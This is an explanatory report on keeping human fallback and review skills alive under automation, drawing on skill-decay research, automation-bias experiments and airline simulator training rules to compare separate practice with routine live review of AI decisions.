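# Simulators, drills and outage exercises as alternatives to routine live review

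## Why practise away from live decisions

Simulators, drills and outage exercises let people practise a task away from the real work, usually because a machine now does most of that work. Airline pilots fly emergencies in replica cockpits, nuclear operators rehearse reactor faults in replica control rooms, and software engineers switch off parts of their own systems to see whether they can bring them back. In all these settings, people stand by to take over when an automated system fails, but that system now does the routine work that used to keep them able to do so.

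Organisations can keep people in practice by leaving them on live work, deciding or checking real cases beside the machine even when it hardly needs them, or they can let the machine do the live work and have people practise elsewhere. The choice has become more pressing as organisations hand decisions to AI systems and then name the people who used to make those decisions as the safeguard.

### Terms

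Fallback skill is the ability of staff to do a task acceptably when the automated system that normally does it is missing or wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a company whose staff review changes to its software with the help of an automated analysis service. Their fallback skill is their ability to keep finding errors without the service when it goes down or when a change takes the software outside the service's validated range.

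In routine live review, people check or decide real cases alongside an automated system as part of their daily work. For example, a bank employee might read every loan application after a model has scored it.

A simulator imitates equipment and its behaviour so that mistakes do no harm. A familiar example is a replica cockpit in which a crew loses an engine on take-off. A drill rehearses the response to an emergency that the organisation has foreseen. For example, a firm might pretend that its main data centre has burned down and have staff restore the service from backups at another site. In an outage exercise, the organisation deliberately causes or stages a failure. Engineers might shut down a database server at a scheduled hour, and the team on duty has to notice, find the cause and recover. Drills and outage exercises overlap, and companies use the terms loosely.

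### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the problem, argues that automation makes people worse at the tasks it leaves them, which are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. In Bainbridge's account, designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, so the operator is left with whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The paper is mainly about process industries, where operators control a continuous physical process from a control room, but it also uses some examples from aircraft.

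When an experienced operator moves a process from one level to another by hand, he makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value. An inexperienced operator overshoots, and the output swings to either side of the target. The difference is largely in timing and in judging the size of a correction, which are the parts of a physical skill that deteriorate most without use. An operator who has spent years watching the process may therefore perform like a beginner when he has to take over. The process has probably also developed a fault by then, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have less skill and more to do.

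Diagnostic skill decays for a related reason. To diagnose an unfamiliar fault, an operator must know well how the plant behaves. People acquire this knowledge only by acting on the plant and seeing what happens, and they retrieve it easily when they use it often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skill of operators who had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would not have that skill.

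Even operators in full practice lack a current picture of the process when they take over from a computer. Operators in manual control keep in mind the results of their recent predictions and decisions, and what they mean to do next. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators summoned by an alarm don't have that time, so they have to act on minimal information.

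Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance studies found that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge questioned what basis he has for doing so if the company used the computer because human judgement fell short.

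To keep manual skill from fading, she suggested letting the operator control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion is "laughable", she went on, then he must have simulator practice. She did not say what would make it laughable, but a later accident offers an illustration. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, discusses the Boeing 777 that crashed on approach to San Francisco in 2013. Its airline required pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Managers can rule out hands-on practice because they see no benefit in it, even when it is physically possible.

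According to Bainbridge, the quality of simulator that operators need depends on what they have to learn. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise faults that show up in steady readings. If a fault shows up only as a change over time, trainees need a simulator that also changes over time. Fast, accurate reactions require a close replica. She thought such replicas were particularly useful for failures that leave operators a little time. With frequent practice, they can learn a manual response so thoroughly that they can use it to steady the process while they work out what is wrong.

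Simulators cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and engineers may be unable to simulate even a predicted fault if they have never seen how the system behaves during it. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Trainers can introduce rare events without warning, and trainees can practise solving problems with the information they have. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

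In 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Controllers in Edmonton received alarms almost at once, but for more than 17 hours they mistook them for signs of column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls with the terrain. The supervisors they called for help made the same mistake. Twice the controllers ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which drove more oil out through the rupture. More than 800,000 gallons spilled. The controllers had trained on simulators, but Strauch reports that their training had become routine over time and left them unprepared to recognise the event. The accident shows that simulator training does not guarantee readiness, though one case cannot prove that a more varied programme would have helped them recognise the rupture.

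Operators get plenty of experience in ordinary work where alarms are frequent, but almost none where they rarely have to step in. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest spending on operator training. Gan and Gan give an economic reason to doubt that organisations will spend the money. In their model, an organisation decides how much checking skill to maintain among staff who work beside an automated checker. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it works, and the less the organisation invests in skill. In a numerical example, detection while the checker works rises from 86.8 percent with the weakest checker to 99.3 percent with the strongest. But the organisation with the strongest checker keeps no routine practice, and when the checker fails after a long working spell, its staff catch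 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0 percent at the organisation with the weakest. These figures are simulated, from parameters that Gan and Gan chose. The result does not depend on carelessness or on shifting the damage onto others, because the modelled organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full harm of the errors it misses.

### Live review or separate practice

Live review lets people practise on current cases with real stakes and keep up with the work as it changes. But it takes labour for every case they handle. Gan and Gan point out that doing the work by hand gives up the speed, volume and cost advantages of full automation.

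Routine live review may also make results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 on Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. These experiments used tasks whose results researchers could score, and the paper leaves open the possibility that carefully designed collaboration could do better. Still, an organisation whose system already outperforms its reviewers should expect, by default, that their corrections will reduce accuracy somewhat.

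In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks relevant to AI oversight. With the forms of AI assistance they tested, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Average scores can therefore improve while reviewers become less useful on the cases an organisation keeps them for.

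It is also uncertain how much practice live review provides. A reviewer who decides a case before seeing the machine's answer exercises the whole skill, but one who approves an answer already on the screen may exercise little of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction, approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. The paper argues more broadly that overseeing such systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, many of them about AI use in general, so it gives reason for concern about live review but does little to measure the problem.

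Some people have come up with Bainbridge's hands-on shift on their own. Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), and some said they occasionally do a task by hand to stay sharp, even when they know that Claude, the company's AI system, could do it. The interviews record only what staff said about themselves, so we cannot tell from them whether this works.

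Separate practice takes no labour from live cases and keeps people whose skills have lapsed away from real decisions. It can also expose a reviewer in one afternoon to a failure they might not meet for years in live work. The risk is that people get better at the exercise but not at the job. Gan and Gan accept that simulations and designed exercises may replace routine work as a source of skill, but argue that counting course hours can't show whether this happens, because it depends on what people learn.

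Any exercise therefore has to meet a standard for realism, transfer and cost. Realism, which specialists call fidelity, is how closely the exercise matches the real task in equipment, system behaviour and the thinking it requires. Transfer is the effect of the practice on performance in a real failure. Cost covers staff time, equipment and any damage the exercise does, and is weighed against the labour and errors of live review. An exercise can do well on one of these and poorly on another. Bainbridge's primitive simulator is cheap and unrealistic, but she thought it adequate for teaching the basic behaviour of a process.

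### Lost skill, missing knowledge and deference

People fail to take over from a machine for reasons other than lost skill, and an exercise that helps with one cause may not help with another. Gan and Gan distinguish between a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated, an expert who has not followed the current situation, and a reviewer who defers to the machine.

Practice is the natural remedy for lost skill. In one study, colonoscopists' detection rate without AI fell after their clinics introduced an AI aid. They may have lost skill, though the study could not exclude other causes.

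Exercises are less able to make up for missing situational knowledge, because a rehearsal last month cannot tell an operator what state the plant is in now. Strauch describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the system's steering limit to silence the alarms, then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. The turns grew, and the mate, not knowing why, switched to manual steering and made the swings worse. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured. Strauch takes this as confirming Bainbridge's prediction that a human who takes over can set the process swinging. But the accident was at least as much about settings the mate didn't know of, and better steering practice would not have told him about them. Exercises can teach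 operators how to catch up, including which readings to look at first, what to ask at a handover, and when to steady the system before diagnosing it. The rest depends on alarms, displays and, where stopping is safe and inexpensive, automatic shutdown.

Deference to AI affects even people whose skill is intact. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Skill does not decay from one image to the next, so decay cannot explain the drop. The AI system was simulated, and the experiment provides little evidence about error rates in a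 working clinic.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether training could reduce deference to an automated aid. They used a simulated spacecraft life-support system and 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. The experimenters warned all the students that it could fail, but only half experienced failures in training, when the aid did not report two faults. In the later test, 80 percent of the students who had only been warned missed the first unreported fault, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced failures. The gap had almost disappeared by the second unreported fault, which suggests that the warned-only students learned much the same lesson from experiencing one failure.

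Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students acted on it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had already looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. The students who had experienced silent failures had learned to distrust the aid's silence, but they trusted its advice as much as before. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and another colleague found that wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not watch more closely while the aid was quiet. The samples were small and the participants were students, but the pattern matters for outage exercises. An exercise that only switches the machine off gives people no advice to judge, so a team could pass it regularly and still accept a wrong answer when the machine is running.

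Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in their review of the wider literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias, the tendency to miss problems that an aid misses and to follow it when it is wrong, affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The student experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. Meeting failures in training made one kind of error less frequent but did not eliminate it, and had no effect on the kind that the students had not rehearsed.

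## How unused skills fade and how practice restores them

How often people need to practise a task depends on how fast their performance declines without practice, a decline psychologists call skill decay. Refreshers have to come before people's skills have declined too far, and the skills used in a single job can decline at very different rates.

### What pilots lost in four months

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) used a simulator to teach people to fly on instruments, controlling an aircraft from its dials without looking outside. One group received twice as much training as the other. Both groups then went four months without practice before a test. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) summarise the result in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The hand-eye skills of scanning instruments and moving controls lasted surprisingly well if the pilots had learned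 them well. Control of the aircraft got worse in places, but never by an amount that would matter in flight. But mental skills had deteriorated significantly, including recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position, calculating in the head and recognising that something was abnormal.

The researchers advised regulators that pilots should learn hand-eye skills thoroughly and then practise them occasionally, but should practise cognitive skills more often, however well they had first learned them. Casner and colleagues saw the same logic in the recency requirements of their own day, which let a person keep the right to do a task only if they had done it within a set period. A pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly without passengers under the rules for visual flight, but could not fly on instruments after six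 months of inactivity.

How well people retain a skill may depend less on whether it is physical or mental than on how closely its parts are connected. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, reviewed the research for NASA, which was planning missions too long for astronauts to rely on simulator practice before launch. They accepted that people generally retain continuous tasks, such as holding a needle on a target, better than step-by-step procedures, but they rejected the idea of two separate kinds of skill. In a tracking task, one movement leads into the next, while the steps of many procedures have little to connect them. If that is right, staff should remember a recovery procedure for longer when each step follows from the one before than when the steps are an arbitrary list.

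Hand-flying skill also fades eventually. Casner and colleagues found it mostly intact in 16 airline pilots, but *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots, found that those with more recent practice tended to fly a manual approach more accurately.

### Average rates of loss

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is a meta-analysis that combined 189 data points from 53 articles to estimate how fast skills fade in general. For each data point, it compared scores at the end of training with scores after a gap, and expressed the drop in standard deviations. After a drop of one standard deviation, the average trainee would score lower than about five in six trainees did at the end of training.

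On average, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. An organisation that judges its drills by speed could therefore overlook most of the loss, because an out-of-practice team may still finish quickly while making more mistakes.

Laboratory studies supplied 88 percent of the data points behind these averages. About half of the gaps in practice lasted a week or less, and only three lasted more than a year. Studies with gaps of one to three months reported less skill loss than studies with gaps of one to seven days, probably because they used different tasks. Arthur and colleagues also found that people kept fixed sequences better than continuous tasks, contrary to their own prediction and to the flying experiment. They suspected that the mix of tasks explained this, since their continuous category included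 problem solving and consisted mostly of cognitive tasks.

The most extensive recent estimate of how fast unused skills fade comes from Tatel's doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), and its journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025). The journal version draws on 1,344 measurements from 457 reports. It covers only skills that involve movement, such as a surgical technique or chest compressions, so it does not directly address purely mental tasks such as judging a loan application. Without regular use, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months. They lost half of their gain in speed after about 13 months, and half of their gain on measures that combined speed and accuracy after about 11.

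Tatel thought the true loss might be greater than the measured average. In 378 of the dissertation's 1,352 measurements, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, so the later test may have continued the training, but 122 were longer. Some people may have practised in the meantime without the researchers recording it, and others may have become more accurate by working more slowly. Many test scores were also averages of several attempts, so people relearned the skill during the test. However, people kept their accuracy better on real-world skills than on artificial laboratory tasks, so an average that includes laboratory tasks may overstate the loss on the job.

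### Short, frequent sessions or one long one

People who have lost a skill usually recover it faster than they first learned it. In *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens trained 38 novices to keep a simulated aircraft steady, then retested them at various times over the next six months. The results suggested that skill fell quickly at first and more slowly later, and that participants regained it faster than they had learned it. Wijlens thought that drawing the retention curve accurately would require a larger experiment, with gaps of up to several years before retesting.

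Quick recovery is little help when the first attempt matters most. Gardlin and Sitterley reported that performance drops most on the first try after a gap. Tatel contrasts riding a bicycle, where an initial wobble does little harm, with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), where the quality of the first compressions and breaths may decide whether the patient survives. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying. This suggests that two years is too long to wait, but a hospital cannot work out from one pass rate at one interval whether to retrain its staff every month or every six months.

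These findings suggest that several short sessions would work better than one long annual session. Suppose every session fully restores a skill and accuracy then falls at a steady rate, with half of the gain gone after 6.5 months. Just before the next session, someone who trains once a year has lost about 92 percent of the gain, while someone who trains every three months has lost about 23 percent. Speed takes twice as long to fall by half, so the losses in speed are about 46 and 12 percent. This comparison assumes that a short session restores as much as a long one. That is plausible for a skill people relearn in a few attempts, because much of a long session would repeat what they had already recovered.

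Occasional practice may also slow the loss itself. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell more slowly when people had some chance to use the skill during the gap or took an earlier test, but speed did not benefit. Tatel compared different studies, which may have differed in other ways. A better way to choose a schedule would be to randomly assign staff to different intervals and test them all at the end.

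People need refreshers even after a long initial course. Training beyond the point of competence, which psychologists call overlearning, helps people retain a skill, but Gardlin and Sitterley reported that the advantage shrinks the longer people go without practice and eventually disappears. The case for short sessions also has limits. In the older research they reviewed, experiments comparing spread-out and concentrated initial training gave inconsistent results, and the amount of training and the complexity of the task mattered more.

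Frequent short sessions therefore seem best suited to tasks that people can repeat in minutes, where accuracy matters and the first attempt counts, such as CPR or the first steps of an emergency procedure. Some practice sessions for a procedure might need no equipment. Arthur and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which mentally rehearsing a task improved performance, more for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. A team could talk through its recovery steps each month and run the full exercise less often. But tracing an unfamiliar fault through a large system may take hours, and splitting that exercise into short sessions could remove the part that most needs practice.

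### Losing practice while still at work

In most of this research, people stop doing a task altogether. Staff who work beside an AI system still see cases and may do some of them alone, so their skills may fade at a different rate.

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot adenomas. Gan and Gan report the study's main result, that the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI fell from 28.4 percent before the system arrived to 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

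The study was observational and compared examinations done without AI before and after the system arrived. Gan and Gan point out that this design cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, in the mix of patients or in other conditions. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so it depends on how many patients have one. If the patients examined without AI after its introduction were at lower risk than those examined before, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill. Doctors used to AI help might also have searched less carefully without it, even if they could still find adenomas when they tried.

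These explanations call for different remedies. Refresher training could restore a lost skill but would do little about a change in patients, and doctors who had become less careful might need a different way of working rather than more practice. An experiment could randomly assign some clinics to adopt the AI system and others to wait. Testing doctors repeatedly on recorded examinations with known answers would remove differences between patients, though people may try harder in a test than in daily work.

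*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites the colonoscopy study as an example of deskilling, which it defines as regression through disuse. Disuse may be the cause, but the study does not establish that. The paper also describes never-skilling, which is failing to acquire a skill in the first place, and mis-skilling, which is learning a flawed version and mistaking it for competence. A refresher is meant to restore a skill the person once had, so a doctor who learned colonoscopy with AI help from the start might need full training without it.

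### How much skill to hold in reserve

Because skill fades and training takes time, staff need more than the minimum skill when a failure begins if they are to cope throughout it. Let K be the minimum skill required, d the fraction lost in each period, and n the number of periods of loss before new training takes effect. After n periods, a fraction (1 − d)ⁿ of the starting skill remains, so staff need to start with at least K/(1 − d)ⁿ to keep at least K.

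In Gan and Gan's example, the required skill is 1, staff lose 10 percent of their skill in each period, and training begun when the failure starts takes four periods to make a difference. Staff therefore have to make the first four decisions with the skill they already have, and they go through three periods of loss before the fourth. If they start with 1, they fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, they must start with 1/0.729, or about 1.372.

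Gan and Gan chose these numbers only for illustration, and their period could be a week or a year. The figures for movement skills suggest one possible scale. If people lose a constant fraction of their gain in accuracy each month, and half of it is gone after 6.5 months, they lose about 10 percent a month. On the same assumption, speed falls by about 5 percent a month. The skill of checking an AI system's decisions may fade at a different rate, so these figures are only a starting point. The table gives the stock required for each unit of minimum skill.

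| Skill lost each month | 3 months of loss | 6 months of loss | 12 months of loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 percent | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.85 |
| 10 percent | 1.37 | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| 20 percent | 1.95 | 3.81 | 14.55 |

When skill fades quickly and training takes long, the reserve becomes unrealistic, because no training programme is likely to give reviewers more than fourteen times the skill they need. An organisation in that position would do better to train people continuously, so that some training is always about to take effect. Gan and Gan show that training already under way reduces the reserve needed if it will take effect during the failure. The reserve can also be smaller if the failure ends before new training would have helped, or if doing the work by hand during the failure keeps people in practice.

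To use the formula, an organisation has to know its rate of skill loss. Gan and Gan suggest repeatedly testing staff, without the automated checker, on new cases with known answers and recording how much they practised between tests. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could show that a team has only about a third of the skill it needs, but it would not reliably detect the loss over a single period. To measure that loss, the organisation would have to leave longer gaps between tests, use more cases or combine results from many people.

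Training that begins after a failure cannot undo the errors that staff miss before it takes effect. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails. Its staff catch 21.5 percent of errors at first, 36.2 percent one period later, 62.6 percent after five periods and 71.5 percent after ten. People tend to relearn a skill faster than they first learn it, so an organisation whose staff once had the skill may recover sooner than one that has to train novices. Its first decisions after the failure still depend on what staff remember.

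An organisation can also ask less of its staff until they recover. Reviewers who accept more false alarms, and send doubtful cases elsewhere or put them on hold, can miss fewer errors without becoming more skilled. In the same simulation, raising the share of sound cases wrongly flagged from 5 to 20 percent increases error detection at the start of the failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. Where the work can safely wait, the organisation can stop making decisions until the checker is back, and may then need little or no reserve.

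## Recurrent simulator training for airline pilots

Airline pilots leave most of each flight to automatic systems, and return to a simulator at least once a year to practise for when those systems fail or give wrong information. Regulators require this recurrent training, which includes both practice and tests, throughout a pilot's career. Researchers have tested pilots during this training, but these pilots also fly passengers every month, so their performance reflects both simulator practice and live work.

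### One training cycle

A full-flight simulator is a replica of one aircraft type's cockpit on a moving platform, with a projected view through the windows. Regulators grade these simulators from Level A to Level D and allow higher-level ones to replace the aircraft in more of the training.

Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a captain who passes a proficiency check in January needs another check or a training course by July, and has to pass a check again by the following January. Other pilots can go longer between sessions. The table shows the longest gaps that the standard rules allow.

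| Requirement | Captains | Other pilots | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check or substitute | A check every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course every 6 | A check or a full simulated flight every 24 months, plus a check or any simulator course every 12 | Simulator or aircraft |
| Flying outside normal limits | 24 months | 24 months | Simulator, Level C or higher |
| Observed scheduled flight | 12 months | None | Aircraft |
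| Three take-offs and landings | 90 days | 90 days | Aircraft or simulator, Level B or higher |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, also approves programmes in which an airline designs its own schedule and content, so not every airline follows this calendar.

In a proficiency check, an FAA inspector or a check pilot (a pilot authorised to test others) watches the crew fly a prescribed list of manoeuvres. The list includes an engine failure on take-off, instrument approaches, and a missed approach, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. If a pilot gets a manoeuvre wrong, the examiner may give extra training during the check and then have the pilot repeat it, along with any others that seem doubtful. A pilot who still fails may not fly for the airline until they pass a proficiency check.

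A simulator course includes at least four hours at the controls, according to the eCFR, with a briefing before and after. Pilots may practise the same manoeuvres as in the check, or they may do line-oriented flight training, in which a complete crew flies two flights like the airline's own and deals with abnormal events and emergencies. The captain has to lead, and both pilots have to share the work and monitor each other and the aircraft.

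Every two years, pilots also practise flying at the aircraft's limits. They fly very slowly by hand, keep control after losing reliable airspeed readings, recover from extreme attitudes and full stalls, and fly a departure and an arrival by hand on instruments. Airlines must use a simulator for this training and for practice in sudden wind changes near the ground. If an airline cannot get enough simulator time, the FAA may let it use another method for up to a year at a time. A proficiency check can replace some other recurrent flight training, but not these two parts, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

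Outside the simulator, jet pilots normally have 24 hours of classroom training a year, including a quiz or other review of what they know about their aircraft. Once a year, a check pilot also watches each captain on an ordinary scheduled flight. Airlines therefore test captains on rare emergencies in the simulator and on routine work in the air.

European rules are similar. Pilots complete recurrent training and a proficiency check every 12 months to renew their rating for an aircraft type (Leonidov, 2025, *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*). Airlines also give their own proficiency check every six months, and one session can count as both checks.

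### Recent experience

Airline pilots have recurrent training every six or twelve months, but they must also meet a recency requirement every 90 days. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, an airline may not use a pilot unless the pilot has made three take-offs and landings in that aircraft type in the past 90 days. Pilots may make all three in a simulator of Level B or higher, so a pilot could meet this requirement and carry passengers without landing the real aircraft for many months. European pilots may also use a full-flight simulator for their three take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days.

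US regulators amended the rules on recency and proficiency checks in June 2024 and had not changed them again by mid-2026.

The US rule includes some protection against superficial practice. A qualified person must occupy every required crew seat, and the crew must use the simulator as if on a normal flight. Instructors may not use the controls that put the simulated aircraft straight back on the approach. Otherwise, a pilot could practise the last minute of a landing three times in a row and skip the work that leads up to it.

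Pilots who miss the 90-day limit must make three take-offs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off in which the most critical engine fails, an approach to the lowest cloud and visibility limits the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot must then certify that they are proficient, and may ask for more manoeuvres first.

Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* reports that relief pilots on international flights, who get few landings because they take over while colleagues rest in the cruise, have long used simulators to restore their recency. Many domestic pilots had to do the same during the pandemic, when airlines grounded much of their fleets.

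The groundings showed that airlines could use simulators to requalify crews who had stopped flying, but not how well those crews flew afterwards, because requalification depends on one supervised session. An airline could check by comparing recordings of approaches flown by returning pilots with those flown by colleagues who had kept flying. The comparison would have to allow for quieter airports and the extra care that returning pilots may take.

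The 90-day rule ensures practice of only a few skills, even when pilots meet it in the air. A flight counts even if the pilot uses the autopilot from soon after take-off until shortly before touchdown. Three such flights provide a few minutes of hand flying and hardly any practice in navigating without the computer or diagnosing a faulty instrument. Mental skills like these faded most in the four-month experiment of 1971, and more recent pilots have also struggled with them.

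### What 747 pilots could do without automation

Casner and colleagues tested seven captains and nine first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the previous year. Each spent about five hours in a Level D simulator at a NASA research centre. They flew to Memphis, an airport new to most of them, with a copilot who carried out instructions but was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

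To test control skills, the researchers varied how much of the flying the automation did. With full automation, the autopilot flew the route and the autothrottle controlled the speed. In the manual condition, pilots moved the controls themselves but kept the autothrottle and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the raw-data condition, they flew from the basic instruments without the autopilot or flight director. The route stayed in the flight management computer throughout.

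The researchers counted a speed error when a pilot was more than 10 knots off the assigned speed, and an altitude error when the aircraft was more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude. During the arrival, as they descended towards the airport, pilots made speed errors on 8 percent of assignments with full automation, 23 percent in the manual condition and 15 percent with raw data. They made altitude errors on 2 percent with full automation and 10 percent in each of the other conditions. Pilots almost never left the assigned course. None of these differences was statistically significant, though 16 pilots are too few to rule out a modest difference.

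Speed errors during the arrival were most common when pilots steered by hand while the autothrottle controlled speed. Casner and colleagues suspected a problem with how the autothrottle works without the autopilot, or with pilots' understanding of it. Flying with partial automation may therefore require a separate skill that practice with all automation switched off would not teach.

Pilots had more trouble in the missed approach, where they have to climb, turn and change speed in quick succession. They made speed errors on 12 of 32 assignments in one hand-flown condition and on 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the 12 errors under the raw-data condition, but according to the text, pilots did worse with the flight director, so it is unclear whether the flight director helped. Otherwise the pilots flew well, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with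 both the autopilot and the flight director off. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' control skills were mostly intact but rusty. They tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

The navigation test gave worse results. Pilots flew an arrival, approach and missed approach without the flight management computer, using radio beacons called VORs. All 16 had learned this method in their early training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, 15 reached it, and the pilots kept to their assigned speeds. But they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, in most cases because they did not start a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart.

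Errors became more common as the flight went on. Four pilots did not set the published course for the final approach. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a crew that cannot see the runway has to climb away. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

Casner and colleagues thought that pilots had stopped checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what should happen next, tasks the computer normally does for them. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture was "flat-out intellectual work". The errors therefore do not seem to come simply from forgetting how to use old equipment.

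In the third part of the study, the researchers introduced three instrument failures without warning. Without telling the pilots, they had also switched off the system that normally alerts crews to such failures. In one failure, the altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in another, the heading indicator was wrong. Other instruments still worked in both cases. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

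| Number of the 16 pilots who | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeed readings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Pilots were good at noticing a problem but less good at checking it and limiting the damage. All five who did not compare altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots slowed until the control column shook, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two warnings before resolving the problem, and the others had 4 to 13. Fifteen pilots eventually identified the airspeed fault, but correct diagnosis did not prevent the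 danger.

All these pilots were required to do recurrent training, and seven said that theirs at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. Those seven did no better on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggested that the sessions may have covered only a few familiar faults, so that pilots learned those faults rather than how to investigate an unfamiliar one. This fits Bainbridge's argument for teaching general strategies. But a comparison of seven pilots with nine could easily miss a real benefit, and it relied on pilots' memories of their training.

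Airline pilots are supposed to review the flight computer's work live on every trip, for example by estimating for themselves when to begin the descent, and this might have kept their navigation skills sharp. During the study's tests, researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the flight computer on, and 5 percent of the time when they navigated without it.

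Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work closely on their regular flights and had lost skill as a result. The correlations cannot establish this, because pilots who were weaker to begin with might also find it harder to stay engaged. Still, most of the pilots made errors when doing the computer's job themselves, despite having supervised it for hundreds of hours on live flights.

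### Choosing scenarios from operational data

Evidence-based training is meant to fix a problem that Casner and colleagues suspected, that crews rehearse only a few familiar faults. Proficiency checks traditionally use a fixed list of manoeuvres, many of which go back to accidents in early jets, so crews who repeat the list know what to expect. Under evidence-based training, airlines choose scenarios from accident and incident reports, recordings of routine flights and earlier training results. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, published a manual on the method in 2013. European regulators have since allowed airlines to use the method in place of the traditional checks.

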